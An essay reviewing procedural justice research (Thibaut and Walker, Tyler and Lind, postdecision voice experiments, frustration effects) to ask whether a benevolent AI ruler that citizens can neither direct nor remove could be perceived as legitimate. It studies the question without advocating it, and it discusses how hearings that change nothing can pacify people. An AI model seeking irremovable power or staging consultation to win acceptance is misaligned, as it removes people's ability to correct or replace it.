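# Whether respect without decision control could legitimate a benevolent AI ruler

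## The question, and what the two theories of fair procedure predict

Procedural justice is a field of social psychology that studies how people react to the way an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from what the decision gives them. It began in the 1970s with experiments on legal disputes. Its main finding is that people who think a procedure was fair accept the result more readily, even when they lose. Researchers have since found this in courts, police stops, workplaces and tax offices in many countries. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviewed a literature of almost 700 articles and treated the finding as settled. Psychologists disagree about the reason for it. Some hold that people value a fair procedure because it gives them influence over the outcome, while others think people value it because they learn from it how the group and its authorities regard them.

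These explanations predict different reactions to a hypothetical benevolent AI ruler, an AI authority that governs well and treats its subjects with respect, but that they can neither direct nor remove. If people want influence, they should see such a ruler as illegitimate however courteous it is. If they want recognition, they might accept it as legitimate.

"Legitimate" has two senses, and psychological research bears on only one of them. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has a right to their obedience. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) defines it as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern, and Tyler and Mentovich divide it into a felt obligation to obey and a sense of trust and confidence in the authorities. Surveys can measure both parts. In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), for example, Tyler asked Californians whether they should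 accept the decisions of leaders in Washington even when they disagreed, and how much they respected Congress. Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual right to rule, whatever anyone believes about it, and surveys cannot establish it. Tyler, quoted by MacCoun, says that his theory leaves open whether anyone should defer to the law and its officials. Philosophers who object to domination, meaning subjection to another's uncontrolled power even when the other is kind, would say that a contented population proves nothing about whether the ruler has a right to rule.

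A story in MacCoun's review shows how far the two can drift apart. At a settlement conference the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse them because she wanted a hearing. So the judge robed, seated her in the witness chair of a deserted courtroom and listened to what she had to say. She then accepted the settlement. The terms had not moved. (She could at least have said no, which is more than the subjects of the AI ruler could do.)

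### The control model

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker set out the older of the two theories in a 1975 book and a 1978 article, "A Theory of Procedure". According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they sorted procedures by who holds two kinds of control. Decision control is power over the decision, for instance through a vote or a veto. Process control is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Two parties who bargain keep both. In mediation, they cede some process control to the mediator but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, the judge decides, but the parties choose what evidence and arguments to present. In a purely autocratic procedure, an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and decides. Later writers often call process control "voice", though strictly voice is only the chance to state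 one's views to whoever decides.

Thibaut and Walker argued that in a sharp conflict of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side will accept the other's solution and bargaining may never end. People turn to a third party when they need a resolution urgently, when no arrangement would please both sides, or when relations are too poor for them to work one out together. It then makes sense to give up the decision, provided that the parties keep control of the process. The judge must decide on the basis of what she hears, so a party who shapes what she hears has what Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice* (2015), call indirect control over the outcome. On this account, people want a hearing because it can help them win, or at least get what they think is fair.

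Thibaut and Walker distinguished conflicts of interest from truth conflicts, in which everyone gains from the correct answer and loses from a wrong one. For truth conflicts, which they modeled on scientific inquiry, they recommended giving both kinds of control to a disinterested investigator. Much of governing involves conflicts of interest, so a defender of the AI ruler could use this recommendation to justify total control by an expert machine only where governing is a matter of finding the right answer. A tax, for example, involves a conflict of interest over who should pay it as well as a factual question about how much money it will raise. For the rare disputes that mix the two, Thibaut and Walker proposed separate stages with separate procedures. MacCoun doubts that such a tidy division survives in practice, and Sevier found in his experiments that the public regards some legal cases,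 such as a "whodunit" murder, as mainly about truth, although Thibaut and Walker had classed all legal cases as conflicts of interest. The line that determines how much control people should keep is therefore open to dispute, and an AI ruler would presumably be the one to draw it.

There is also some doubt about how willing people are to hand over decisions. *Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, predicted that people would like a procedure better the more it gave the decision to a third party and the evidence to the disputants. The team described twelve procedures, from an autocratic judge to unaided bargaining, to 128 students in Chapel Hill and another 128 in Hamburg. The Americans liked the adversary trial best and bargaining least, roughly as the theory predicts. The Germans liked mediation with representatives best and a single investigator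 working under an active judge least, and in every role they leaned toward procedures that left the decision with the parties. Even in Chapel Hill, the preference for a third-party decision was reliable only among students who played the third party and among disputants who did not know which side the evidence favored.

The preference for process control seems more robust. *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness* (1983) reports an experiment that placed 119 undergraduates in apparent conflict with other participants and varied both how much control they had over the hearing and whether the decision bound them. The students judged the procedure fairer when they had high process control, whether or not the decision was binding. This is a problem for a theory that treats process control as compensation for lost decision control, since people who could still reject the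 decision wanted process control too. But the problem is slight, because a favorable ruling is worth having even when it is only advice.

### The relational model

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind offered a different explanation in 1988, the group-value model, and in 1992 extended it into a relational model of why people defer to authorities. In their theory, people draw part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to, but cannot directly observe what a group thinks of them. They therefore treat the conduct of those who act on the group's behalf, such as judges, police officers and supervisors, as evidence of their place in it. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) explains that, under this theory, a fair procedure reassures a person that the group will not exclude her or relegate her to second-class status.

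Three signals carry most of this information. Standing is recognition as a full and respected member, and authorities convey it through politeness, dignity and regard for a person's rights. Neutrality means deciding without bias, from an open and accurate view of the facts. Trustworthiness is the perceived benevolence of the authority, its wish to consider people's needs and to treat them fairly. (Lind and colleagues later preferred the terms "status recognition" and "trust in benevolence" for standing and trustworthiness.)

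None of these is a form of control, and an authority with total power could in principle send all of them. Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000) argue in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* that respect has a practical advantage, because an authority can seldom give every party the outcome it wants but can treat every party with respect. They predicted that in most circumstances people would give treatment more weight than outcomes when evaluating authorities. In two surveys of employees who had taken a problem to a supervisor or had a dispute with one, treatment predicted willingness to accept the supervisor's decision with standardized weights of .67 and .66, compared with .25 and .22 for what the employees got out of it.

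Power seems to make trustworthiness in particular more important. Lind and colleagues reasoned that when a third party enters a dispute, power shifts toward it, and people begin to worry about arbitrary or malevolent acts. In their data, trust in benevolence was more closely tied to fairness judgments when a third party was involved than when two people dealt with each other directly. MacCoun reports related experiments by Kees van den Bos and colleagues in which having a voice mattered less once people knew whether the authority was trustworthy. Benevolence may therefore partly substitute for control. Students judging disputes are in a very different position from people under a ruler nobody can dismiss, but the findings point in the ruler's favor, so long as people believe in its goodwill.

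Tyler and colleagues also measured power distance, the degree to which people prefer autocratic to consultative authority. Among employees in the United States, those low in power distance gave treatment a weight of .71 and outcomes .22, while those high in power distance gave treatment .31 and outcomes .59. So good treatment does least to win over the people most comfortable with an autocrat, and the people who respond to it most want authorities to consult them and think it proper to disagree. A ruler might still satisfy people who prefer autocratic authority by delivering good outcomes, but respect alone would not be enough.

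### Three ways to have no control

A citizen under the AI ruler may lack any of three kinds of control: a vote on a decision, influence over it, and removability. She has influence if what she says or shows could change the decision. Removability is the power to replace, overrule or switch off the authority. A person can have one of these without the others. A litigant before an appointed judge has no vote and cannot dismiss the judge, but her evidence may decide the case. A voter whose representatives ignore her between elections has no influence on today's decision but can help to vote them out next year.

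The control model gives no reason in principle to object to the missing vote. Thibaut and Walker even recommend leaving the verdict to someone else when interests conflict. Their theory gives the clearest grounds for objecting to the lack of influence. On their account, process control is worth having because it affects outcomes, so a hearing that cannot affect the outcome is pointless.

The theory barely covers removability, because Thibaut and Walker built it for single disputes, after which the parties go home. It can be extended by treating the power to dismiss an authority as a kind of indirect control over all its later decisions, since an authority that might lose its place has a reason to listen. The closest idea in the early literature is the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's correctability rule, which Bobocel and Gosse describe as requiring a fair procedure to provide opportunities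 to modify and reverse incorrect decisions. But that rule applies only to decisions, so an AI ruler could run an excellent appeals office and still be irremovable.

The definition of the benevolent AI ruler therefore leaves open whether its subjects have any influence. They have no vote and cannot remove it, but they might still influence its decisions if it takes their evidence seriously and changes course when the evidence is good. A control theorist could regard such a ruler as a sort of permanent judge and find it tolerable, so the hard case is a ruler that listens politely after it has already made up its mind.

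The evidence for the relational model also leaves open whether fair procedure would legitimate a ruler whom people couldn't remove. In one of the experiments in *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler asked 502 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area to imagine a congressional committee deciding whether to fund hospitals that perform abortions. The committee either represented all points of view or leaned to one side, and it either held hearings where everyone could speak or met behind closed doors. Balance and open hearings each made people more willing to vote for a member of Congress who supported the committee's decision, although agreement with the decision mattered much more. Procedure therefore did affect legitimacy, but Tyler measured legitimacy by people's willingness to elect someone, which presupposes that they could also vote her out. The experiment can't show how much of the effect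 would remain without that power.

### One tax under four arrangements

Suppose an AI ruler must set a fuel tax to pay for hospitals. A woman with a long drive to work pays an extra 300 dollars a year under each of four arrangements. She has no vote and no way to remove the ruler in any of them.

Where citizens have influence, the ruler considers their evidence before setting the rate and will change the rate if the evidence warrants it. Here, the citizen submits evidence, but it is not enough to change the rate. Where citizens have no influence, the ruler sets the rate from its own data, and no submission can change it. A respectful ruler explains its reasons, answers her objections and shows that it understands her situation. A dismissive one sends a bill and brushes aside her complaint. The two theories predict how legitimate she will find the ruler in each case, as follows.

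| Arrangement | Control model | Relational model |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful ruler, citizens have influence | High | High |
| Dismissive ruler, citizens have influence | Fairly high: her evidence could have changed the rate | Low: the treatment tells her that she counts for little |
| Respectful ruler, no influence | Low: nothing she said could have helped her | High: she has seen respect, even-handedness and goodwill |
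| Dismissive ruler, no influence | Low | Low |

The two theories make different predictions only in the two middle rows. The hard case is a benevolent AI ruler that respects citizens but gives them no influence. Much of the literature shows that people like respectful authorities that also listen to them, but this evidence does not help us choose between the theories.

These predictions are about what the woman believes, and she may pay her taxes regardless. Levi and colleagues expect a legitimate government to get more willing tax compliance, and several studies in MacCoun's review connect perceived fairness with paying taxes. But the connection can be weak. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted acceptance of their decisions with weights of .46 and .32, but predicted compliance with weights of only .12 and .06. Tyler and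 Huo attributed this to fear of punishment, which can produce compliance without acceptance. The four arrangements might therefore raise about the same revenue even if people felt very differently about paying.

### When control is itself a mark of respect

The table treats the theories as rivals, which is cleaner than their authors intended. Bobocel and Gosse note that Lind and Tyler, in 1988, expected both motives to operate side by side. A simple equation, offered only as an illustration, makes room for that:

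legitimacy = a × control + b × respect

A pure control theorist sets b at zero, a pure relational theorist sets a at zero, and most people in the field would put both somewhere above it. But the equation assumes that one can change control and leave respect where it was. There is a third possibility, which is that giving people control is one of the ways of showing them respect. Write respect as courtesy plus c × control, where c stands for how strongly control signals standing. Then:

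legitimacy = (a + b × c) × control + b × courtesy

Even if people care nothing for influence as such, so that a is zero, taking control away now costs b × c.

The relational theorists Lind and Tyler suggested in 1988 that the chance to speak makes a procedure seem fair partly because it makes people feel included. Lind and colleagues tested this with students from the United States, Germany and Hong Kong, who recalled real disputes, and with American and Japanese students, who judged an imaginary one. If voice works through signals of standing, neutrality and trustworthiness, holding those three constant should largely remove the link between voice and fairness. In both studies the signals did appear to explain the effect of voice. This can be read as evidence against the control model, but it also means that voice helped produce the signals. A ruler that abolished voice, or let people speak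 without influence, might therefore find the signals harder to send.

The same caution applies to what looks like the best estimate of a. In a survey in *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler asked people whether average citizens could present their views to Congress and whether those views had any influence, and combined the answers into one index. With the relational signals in the analysis, this index had a weight of .03 in predicting whether people thought Congress made decisions fairly, −.02 for support for Congress and −.10 for the felt obligation to obey. The weights for neutrality were .31, .24 and .26. Because these weights hold the relational signals fixed, they estimate a and leave out b × c, the part of control's effect that passes through respect, so citizens may care more about influence than the index's small weights suggest. Tyler's neutrality index also included a question about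 whether Congress gives equal consideration to the views of all groups, which is close to a question about voice. All his respondents lived under a legislature that voters can replace, so removability did not vary.

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a is 0, b (the weight on courtesy) is 1 and c (the weight on control) is 0.5, and that courtesy and control each score either 0 or 1. A respectful ruler then scores 1.5 if citizens have influence and 1 if they don't, while a dismissive ruler scores 0.5 and 0 respectively. Respect adds more legitimacy than influence does, but the respectful ruler still has a third less legitimacy without citizen influence than with it. A harsher version would multiply courtesy by control instead of adding them, on the assumption that people see courtesy without influence as a performance. The respectful ruler that nobody can influence would then score 0,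 the same as a dismissive one.

Whether people would take the loss of control as a slight depends on whom they compare themselves with. Relational theorists define standing as full rather than second-class membership in a group. When a state gives only some adults the vote, the others learn that they have lower standing. An AI ruler would exclude everyone, so its defender can argue that no citizen ranks below any other and nobody has lost standing, but this seems to overlook other comparisons. A person who voted last year and cannot vote this year may compare herself with her former self, or with the ruler, and infer that the ruler does not trust her judgment. The relational model's prediction for an AI ruler depends on which comparison people would make, and the model does not settle that.

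An experiment can remove people's influence over a decision while still treating them courteously. With postdecision voice, people state their views only after the decision-maker has settled the matter. If being heard still makes the procedure seem fairer to them, the reason cannot be that they had a chance to change the result.

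## An experiment in which people spoke after the decision was fixed

Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick (1985) had already tried to show, in *Influence of Voice on Satisfaction with Leaders*, that people value a hearing for reasons other than influence. They contrasted a "rational" view, essentially the control model, with a "value-expressive" view, on which people like to tell an authority what they think whether or not it helps them. Menke (1990) explains in *Voice Content* that if the rational view is right, people who speak without influence should gain nothing from it and might even feel more unjustly treated.

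Three studies tested these views. In one, defendants answered questions about their cases in traffic and misdemeanor court. In another, students answered questions about their teachers' grading. In the third, people read descriptions of a political decision that varied in process control and decision control. People thought better of the authority when they had more chance to give their side, even when they had little control over the decision.

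A control theorist could accept all of this, because a defendant may agree that the judge alone decided her case and still believe that her testimony could have changed his mind. In the two surveys, people who liked the authority may also have remembered a fuller hearing than they got. The written descriptions avoided that problem, but a reader who learns that officials keep the decision to themselves can still assume that they listen first. As long as people speak before the decision is made, they can hope to affect it.

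In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tried to remove the hope of influencing the decision by letting some people speak only after it was made. They asked 179 male undergraduates to put together course schedules, and an experimenter set each student a goal for how many to complete. Students in the no-voice condition were only told the goal. In the postdecision condition, the experimenter announced the goal, said it was final, and then asked for the student's opinion. In the predecision condition, the experimenter proposed a goal, asked for the student's opinion, and then set a lower goal. The team crossed these three conditions with three others that varied the information students received, making nine groups of about twenty. Afterwards, the students rated the procedure, their control over the goal, and their acceptance of it.

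| Average rating | No voice | Postdecision voice | Predecision voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure (5-point scale) | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Felt control | 1.68 | 2.52 | 3.26 |
| Acceptance of the goal | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |

Speaking too late to change anything raised the fairness rating by 0.72 points, and speaking in time added another 0.55. So about 57 percent of the 1.27-point gain came without influence over the decision. This seems to contradict both a pure control theory, which predicts no first gain, and a pure relational theory, which predicts no second gain. Menke found a similar mixture in an experiment with 104 students who reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They thought the procedure fairer when the person in charge treated people considerately, and also when what they said could make a difference.

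However, the 0.55 points cannot be attributed to influence alone. The students who spoke before the decision was fixed also ended up with an easier goal than the one they had first heard, and may simply have been pleased about that. An experimenter who changes a goal in response to an argument also shows some respect for the person who made it, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that respect from the effect of influence itself.

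Goal acceptance may matter more to a ruler than fairness, because it concerns people's willingness to take on a demand that somebody else has made. Postdecision voice accounted for 1.34 of the 1.60 points gained in goal acceptance, or 84 percent, and real influence added only 0.26. If those proportions held for a fuel tax, a ruler who set the rate and then listened to everyone would lose fairly little acceptance by deciding first.

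### Control that the students felt but did not have

The ratings of felt control make this result much harder to interpret. Students with postdecision voice had no influence over the goal, and the experimenter had told them so, but they still reported more control than students who had not spoken (2.52 against 1.68). This increase was a little over half as large as the one reported by students with real influence. Felt control therefore followed much the same pattern as fairness across the groups. When Lind, Kanfer and Earley adjusted the fairness ratings for felt control, the share of the variance explained by voice fell from 19 percent to 3 percent.

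The students may have been under an illusion of control. They may not have believed the experimenter, or may have thought that a good enough argument would reopen the matter. They may also have expected their comments to affect some later goal. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites work by Debra Shapiro and Jeanne Brett indicating that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect what they get. If so, students in the postdecision condition still thought they might have influence, and the control model would need little change, because people would still want influence but would tend to see it where there is none.

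The other reading is that the question about control picked up a feeling of being included. A student who is asked for his opinion might feel that he counts, and so rate both fairness and control higher, since being listened to is in a loose sense having a part in what happens. Adjusting for felt control would then remove most of the effect of voice even though control had not produced it. Both readings predict the fall from 19 percent to 3 percent. The statistics show that felt control and fairness moved together, but they cannot show which came first or whether something else caused both.

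If the postdecision effect comes from feeling included, a benevolent AI ruler can be completely candid. It can tell the woman with the long drive that the rate is final, ask what the tax will do to her, and expect her to think better of the ruler for asking. But if the effect comes from an illusion, her good opinion depends on a mistake, and a ruler that respected her would presumably want to correct it. The more clearly it corrected her, the less it would gain from the hearing.

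Hildreth and colleagues offer some evidence on each side. In their first study, 129 students listed as many uses as they could for a cardboard box, and the more creative half would win five dollars. Some of them then wrote an explanation of why their ideas were creative. The others heard that participants normally do this, but that today they would write about their hometown instead. Before learning the results, the students who had explained their ideas were more confident of winning than the others, although giving everyone a say cannot raise everyone's chances when only half can win. So people do overestimate how much a chance to speak helps them, as the illusion reading requires.

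Yet this confidence did not explain why they thought the contest fairer (6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale). In a second study with 355 participants, Hildreth and colleagues also measured how far people felt that the experimenter valued and cared about them. That feeling accounted for the difference in fairness ratings between people who had a say and people who had explicitly lost one, while the expectation of winning again did not. This favors the inclusion reading, but two problems weaken the evidence. First, feeling valued and rating the contest as fair correlated at .67, about what one would expect if both partly reflected a general liking for the session. Second, a person can feel that she has influenced a judge and still expect to lose, so felt influence could matter even if the expectation of winning does not.

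*How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, reports an experiment in a Cologne laboratory in which two people earned a joint sum of real money by doing unequal amounts of work. The experimenters asked a third person, who had no stake, to divide it fairly. In some groups, the person who had done more work could first tell the decision-maker what division seemed fair. These workers rated their influence at about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 1.90 for workers who couldn't speak, but they didn't expect more money and, if anything, expected slightly less. So felt influence might still be what people like about a hearing, even when they have no particular hope of profiting from it.

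In the second study by Hildreth and colleagues, a third group wrote about their hometowns without ever hearing that anyone had the chance to explain their ideas. Their average fairness rating, 6.28, fell between those of the people who had a say (6.58) and the people who had explicitly lost one (6.09). Feeling valued did not explain the gap between this group and the people with a say. Some of the apparent benefit of having a say may therefore be the harm of losing one. An AI ruler that took over from an elected government would rule people who knew they used to have a say. Offering them no hearing at all would probably damage its legitimacy, and even a hearing held after the decision was fixed might seem good by comparison.

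### Later tests

The finding that voice without influence is better than no voice has held up in several later experiments. In *Non-instrumental voice and extra-role behaviour*, Platow, Filardo and colleagues varied whether people's opinions carried any weight with an authority, then observed how willing people were to do more than their role required. In both experiments, people who spoke without influence did more than people who did not speak. This extends the 1990 result from ratings to behavior. In the second experiment, judgments that the procedure was fair explained the effect, but respect from the group and identification with it did not. That fits less well with the relational model, which says that a hearing conveys respect.

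A later pair of experiments gives that model better support. In *Two experimental tests of relational models of procedural justice*, Platow, Eggins and colleagues (2013) again used a hearing that could not affect the decision, but varied who offered it. In Australia, the authority came from the participants' own university or another one. In India, where participants read a scenario, the authority belonged to their own religion or another one. People found the same hearing fairer and more respectful when the authority belonged to their group. In India, they also thought they would be more likely to protest after such a hearing from an outsider. An illusion of control alone does not easily explain why the listener's religion should matter, unless people think members of their own group are easier to sway.

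Kleine and colleagues describe a similar finding from an experiment by the economists Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Players accepted low offers more often when they could express themselves after the proposer made the offer, even though speaking could not improve it. But unlike the AI ruler's subjects, these players could veto the offer.

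In their own experiment, Kleine and colleagues measured goodwill by how much money workers gave the decision-maker. After she had chosen a division, but before the workers knew what it was, each worker received a fresh sum and stated how much of it he would give her under every division she might have chosen. Workers who had spoken gave about 210 or 181 units on average, depending on how much they could say, while those who had not spoken gave 103. Those who had spoken gave more even under most of the divisions that left them with less than half. Voice made no difference when the possible recipient was a charity, so it seems to have changed how workers felt about the decision-maker and not their general mood. Oddly, the decision-makers had awarded less to the workers who spoke than to the silent ones. Because the workers spoke before the decision and could have swayed it, the experiment does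 not test postdecision voice, but it does suggest that a hearing can create goodwill in people who gained nothing material from it.

But nearly all of that extra generosity came from women. Men gave about 100 units whether they had spoken or not, while women gave more than twice as much if they had spoken. Lind, Kanfer and Earley studied only men, and found a large effect on what they said about the procedure. Perhaps voice changes men's opinions more than their generosity, or perhaps the difference between the sexes was due to chance. Kleine and colleagues had not predicted the difference, and only 39 of the workers in the comparison were men.

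Workplace research has given less support to the idea that speaking has value by itself. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting. Voice was related to perceived fairness through control, and the analysis did not confirm any value-expressive effect. A survey cannot establish causes as an experiment can, but these workers had a continuing relationship with the people who set their budgets and presumably knew something of what happened to their suggestions. In these respects, they resemble a ruler's subjects more closely than participants in a one-time experiment do.

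Two studies by Derek Avery tested which part of having a voice affects perceived fairness. In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings, while actually speaking did not. This fits the relational model fairly well, because a person can feel respected by the offer of a hearing without taking it up. It would also be convenient for a ruler, who might reassure millions of people by offering hearings they never used. But Avery and Quiñones (2002), in *Disentangling the effects of voice*, found the lowest fairness ratings among students who had no official opportunity to speak, spoke up a great deal anyway and had no effect. A ruler can hardly count on the offer of a hearing to satisfy its most persistent critics.

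Being able to speak may also make people work harder. *The Impact Of Procedural And Distributive Justice On Satisfaction And Manufacturing Performance* (Lindquist and Rausch, 2021) repeated an experiment from 1995 and found that participants with a voice but no vote outperformed both those with a vote but no voice and those with neither. The original experiment had found no such difference. The new result gives some support to the view that people can do without decision control, but it compares a voice with a vote and does not show how people would perform if they spoke only after the decision had been made.

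### From a scheduling task to a ruler

Lind, Kanfer and Earley showed that people may judge a decision fairer if somebody listens to them, even after it can no longer be changed. They did not ask whether the experimenter had a right to the students' obedience. People who volunteer for a study are unlikely to dispute that the experimenter may set the task, so the students could regard the procedure as fair without deciding whether the experimenter should be in charge. With an AI ruler, people would question that from the start.

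The stakes were also tiny, since a student who disliked his goal had to put up with it for only part of one session, and a courteous conversation may matter more in that situation. Field research partly answers this worry by showing that people still care how they are treated when real money is involved. MacCoun reports that litigants in New Jersey's court-ordered arbitration rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning, and that in federal arbitration the decision to accept an award depended more on the perceived fairness of the procedure than on the size of the award. But those litigants spoke before the arbitrator ruled and could reject the award and go to trial. Neither the field research nor the 1990 experiment shows how people respond when the stakes are high and what they say cannot affect the decision.

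The students could also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, from whom the field took the word "voice", had paired it with "exit", the option of walking away from an unsatisfactory exchange. Menke observed in 1990 that models of procedural justice included voice but left out exit. The omission does little harm in a laboratory, where everyone can go home, but whether people can leave may affect how they take an invitation to comment. They may well see it as a courtesy from an authority they can walk away from, but might take the same words quite differently from a ruler that nobody can escape or replace. No experiment on postdecision voice has put people in that position.

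It probably also helped that the listener was a human from the students' own university. If a hearing that can't change the decision loses some of its value when someone from another university or religion holds it, an AI might gain less from holding one than the experimenter did. How much less would depend on whether people saw the AI as acting for their group or as an outsider.

Finally, the experiment took one session. Each student heard one goal, gave one opinion and had no time to learn whether opinions usually affected decisions. Those who spoke before the decision saw the goal lowered at once, which gave them reason to think their opinions counted. A ruler would hold hearings for years, and its subjects could compare their experiences. If they had wrongly believed that the hearings gave them influence, they could find out, and some experiments have found that people who discover this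 react worse than people who never spoke.

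## When people learn that their voice changes nothing

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger found that people can resent a bad outcome more when they have had a say than when they have not, which became known as the frustration effect. In *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977), some underpaid workers could tell the person who set their pay what they thought of it, while others could not. Their pay then either improved over successive rounds or stayed low. In 1979, Folger and three colleagues added the opinion of a peer, who might agree with the worker that the outcome was unfair. Voice tended to help people whose pay improved, but it did harm when the outcome stayed unfair, particularly if a peer agreed that it was unfair.

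In the fuel tax example, the ruler gives the woman with the long drive a reason to think the rate is open by asking for her views. To answer, she must work out what rate would be fair and why. Folger later argued, in a theory that MacCoun summarizes, that people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. The hearing has given her a better outcome to imagine. If the rate stays the same, she may at first suppose that her evidence was weak. She has less reason to think so after several years of refusals, and even less once she learns that her neighbors sent in similar evidence and got the same reply.

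She could still imagine a lower rate if the hearing were abolished. MacCoun reports two experiments in which people objected most to having no voice when a better outcome had been close.

Repeated refusals could quickly erode her confidence. As a rough calculation, suppose she starts out 80 percent sure that the ruler weighs what citizens tell it, and assumes that a ruler that did so would accept an objection like hers one time in four. She should be 75 percent sure after one refusal and 18 percent sure after ten. But if she assumes that a sincere ruler would accept only one such objection in fifty, ten refusals leave her 77 percent sure. A highly competent AI ruler would have foreseen most objections before anyone raised them, so it might consider every submission honestly and still refuse nearly all of them. Citizens used to how often human officials concede would probably conclude that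 it was only pretending to listen.

### Asking people and then overruling them

One refusal can be enough to do damage. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011) paired people in a game. One player, the agent, started with 12 points worth $1.50 each and could transfer some to the other, the principal, who gained two points for every point transferred. Before any transfer, each player chose one of five rules for how much transfers of different sizes would cost the agent. The principal could pay a fee to learn the agent's choice, and then imposed either that rule or his own.

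Agents transferred the most when the principal consulted them and followed their choice. They transferred 28 percent less when he did not consult them, and 46 percent less when he consulted them and then overruled them. Agents who were consulted and overruled therefore transferred about a quarter less than those who were never consulted.

Part of this gap may have other causes, because the principals chose whom to overrule. Certain rules made small transfers cheap, and an agent who picked one of them may have been stingy, and looked it, before the principal did anything. The first stage recorded agents' choices partly so that the analysis could allow for such differences. Some of the agents who were not consulted presumably also got the rule they wanted by luck, which could not happen to an agent who was overruled. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that consulting people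 never does harm.

Of the principals who overruled the agent, 60 percent said their own rule was better because it was fairer or would lead to larger payoffs. Only 4 percent of principals said they had ignored the agent's choice to keep control. Like most of these principals, a benevolent AI ruler would overrule people because it thought its own plan was better, and its good intentions might not prevent the same resentment.

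Field evidence suggests the same, though less clearly. Organizational researchers use the term "pseudo-voice" for when a manager invites comments with no intention of considering them. A machine operator in a textile printing factory told one team of researchers that management had always settled the matter before asking anyone's opinion. In a survey at a Dutch healthcare institution, 137 employees rated their chance to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded what they said, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who had more opportunity to speak generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt more disregarded. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict with their colleagues.

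The researchers concluded that offering employees a voice backfires when they think it is a pretense, but the figures seem to show only that the benefit of voice shrank as perceived disregard rose, without turning into harm over most of the observed range. Average disregard was 2.08 on a seven-point scale, and the coefficients imply that the opportunity to speak would start to discourage people only at a rating above 3, where there were few employees. We also cannot tell from a single survey whether employees fell silent because managers ignored them or whether quiet employees assumed that nobody would listen.

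Voice can also fail to help when everyone is sincere. *When do fair procedures not matter?* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies, with 108 and 277 participants, in which having a voice did not make the procedure or the outcome seem fairer when the outcome violated a central part of a person's identity. A ruler's hearings might therefore make a fuel tax seem fairer, but not a decision about religious schooling or the language of the courts.

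None of this research follows the same people through years of unsuccessful hearings. Nieberle and Fladerer note in *Voice Echoes* that scholars have studied employee voice for fifty years but have only recently begun to focus on how speaking up affects the speakers and the people around them.

### Cohen's objection

The frustration effect is a problem for a ruler that wants its hearings to bring acceptance, but it also suggests, reassuringly, that people notice when a hearing cannot affect the decision. Ronald Cohen worried in 1985 that they might not. Writing about schemes that let employees take part in company decisions, he argued that employers and employees have conflicting interests, and that an employer can use limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment." In his account, employees feel that the procedure is fair and so stop asking whether the outcome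 is fair.

MacCoun treats this as a case of false consciousness, originally the Marxist idea that political and market institutions keep workers ignorant of how capitalism works. He compares it with the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1952 account of confidence tricksters, who "cool out" a victim by helping him accept his loss and go home quietly, often with some consoling new status. Goffman thought complaint departments did much the same. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who understood the research well and asked him and another researcher how to make clients' meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

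Many social scientists dislike the idea of false consciousness because it implies that scholars understand people's lives better than those people do. MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does, which doesn't require researchers to decide which outcomes are just. For example, they could ask citizens how often hearings change decisions and then count how often they do. The Dutch survey allows a crude version of this test, since 14 managers answered the same questions as the employees. The managers rated their own disregard at 2.50, while the employees rated it at 2.08. This suggests that employees gave their managers slightly too much credit, though the gap could easily be misleading with so few managers.

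What people want from a procedure is harder to establish. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that seemed likely to get them the best result. Once they knew the outcome, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. Tyler and his colleagues think the later judgment is the truer one, because people overestimate how self-interested they are until they have experienced a procedure. MacCoun suspects that the later judgment may also be a way of accepting a result that can no longer be changed.

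If people judge an AI ruler by results before it takes power and by how it treats them afterwards, a population could refuse to hand over power and yet be content ten years after somebody handed it over anyway. A survey would then record perceived legitimacy, even if those people never had good reason to agree to the handover.

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because the same wish for voice and dignity that helps people with conflicting interests cooperate also lets those in power manipulate them. Relational theorists have acknowledged this too. In 1986, Tyler and Kathleen McGraw argued that people learn from their culture to notice whether they can speak and to overlook whether they have any control.

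### Lind and Tyler's reply

Lind and Tyler responded to the frustration findings in their 1988 book on procedural justice. They thought such effects were rare and arose only where the procedure was so blatantly biased that people had good grounds to call the hearing a sham. In other cases, they expected voice to help even those who lose. If they are right, hearings that change nothing are unlikely to frustrate people when the ruler is visibly neutral.

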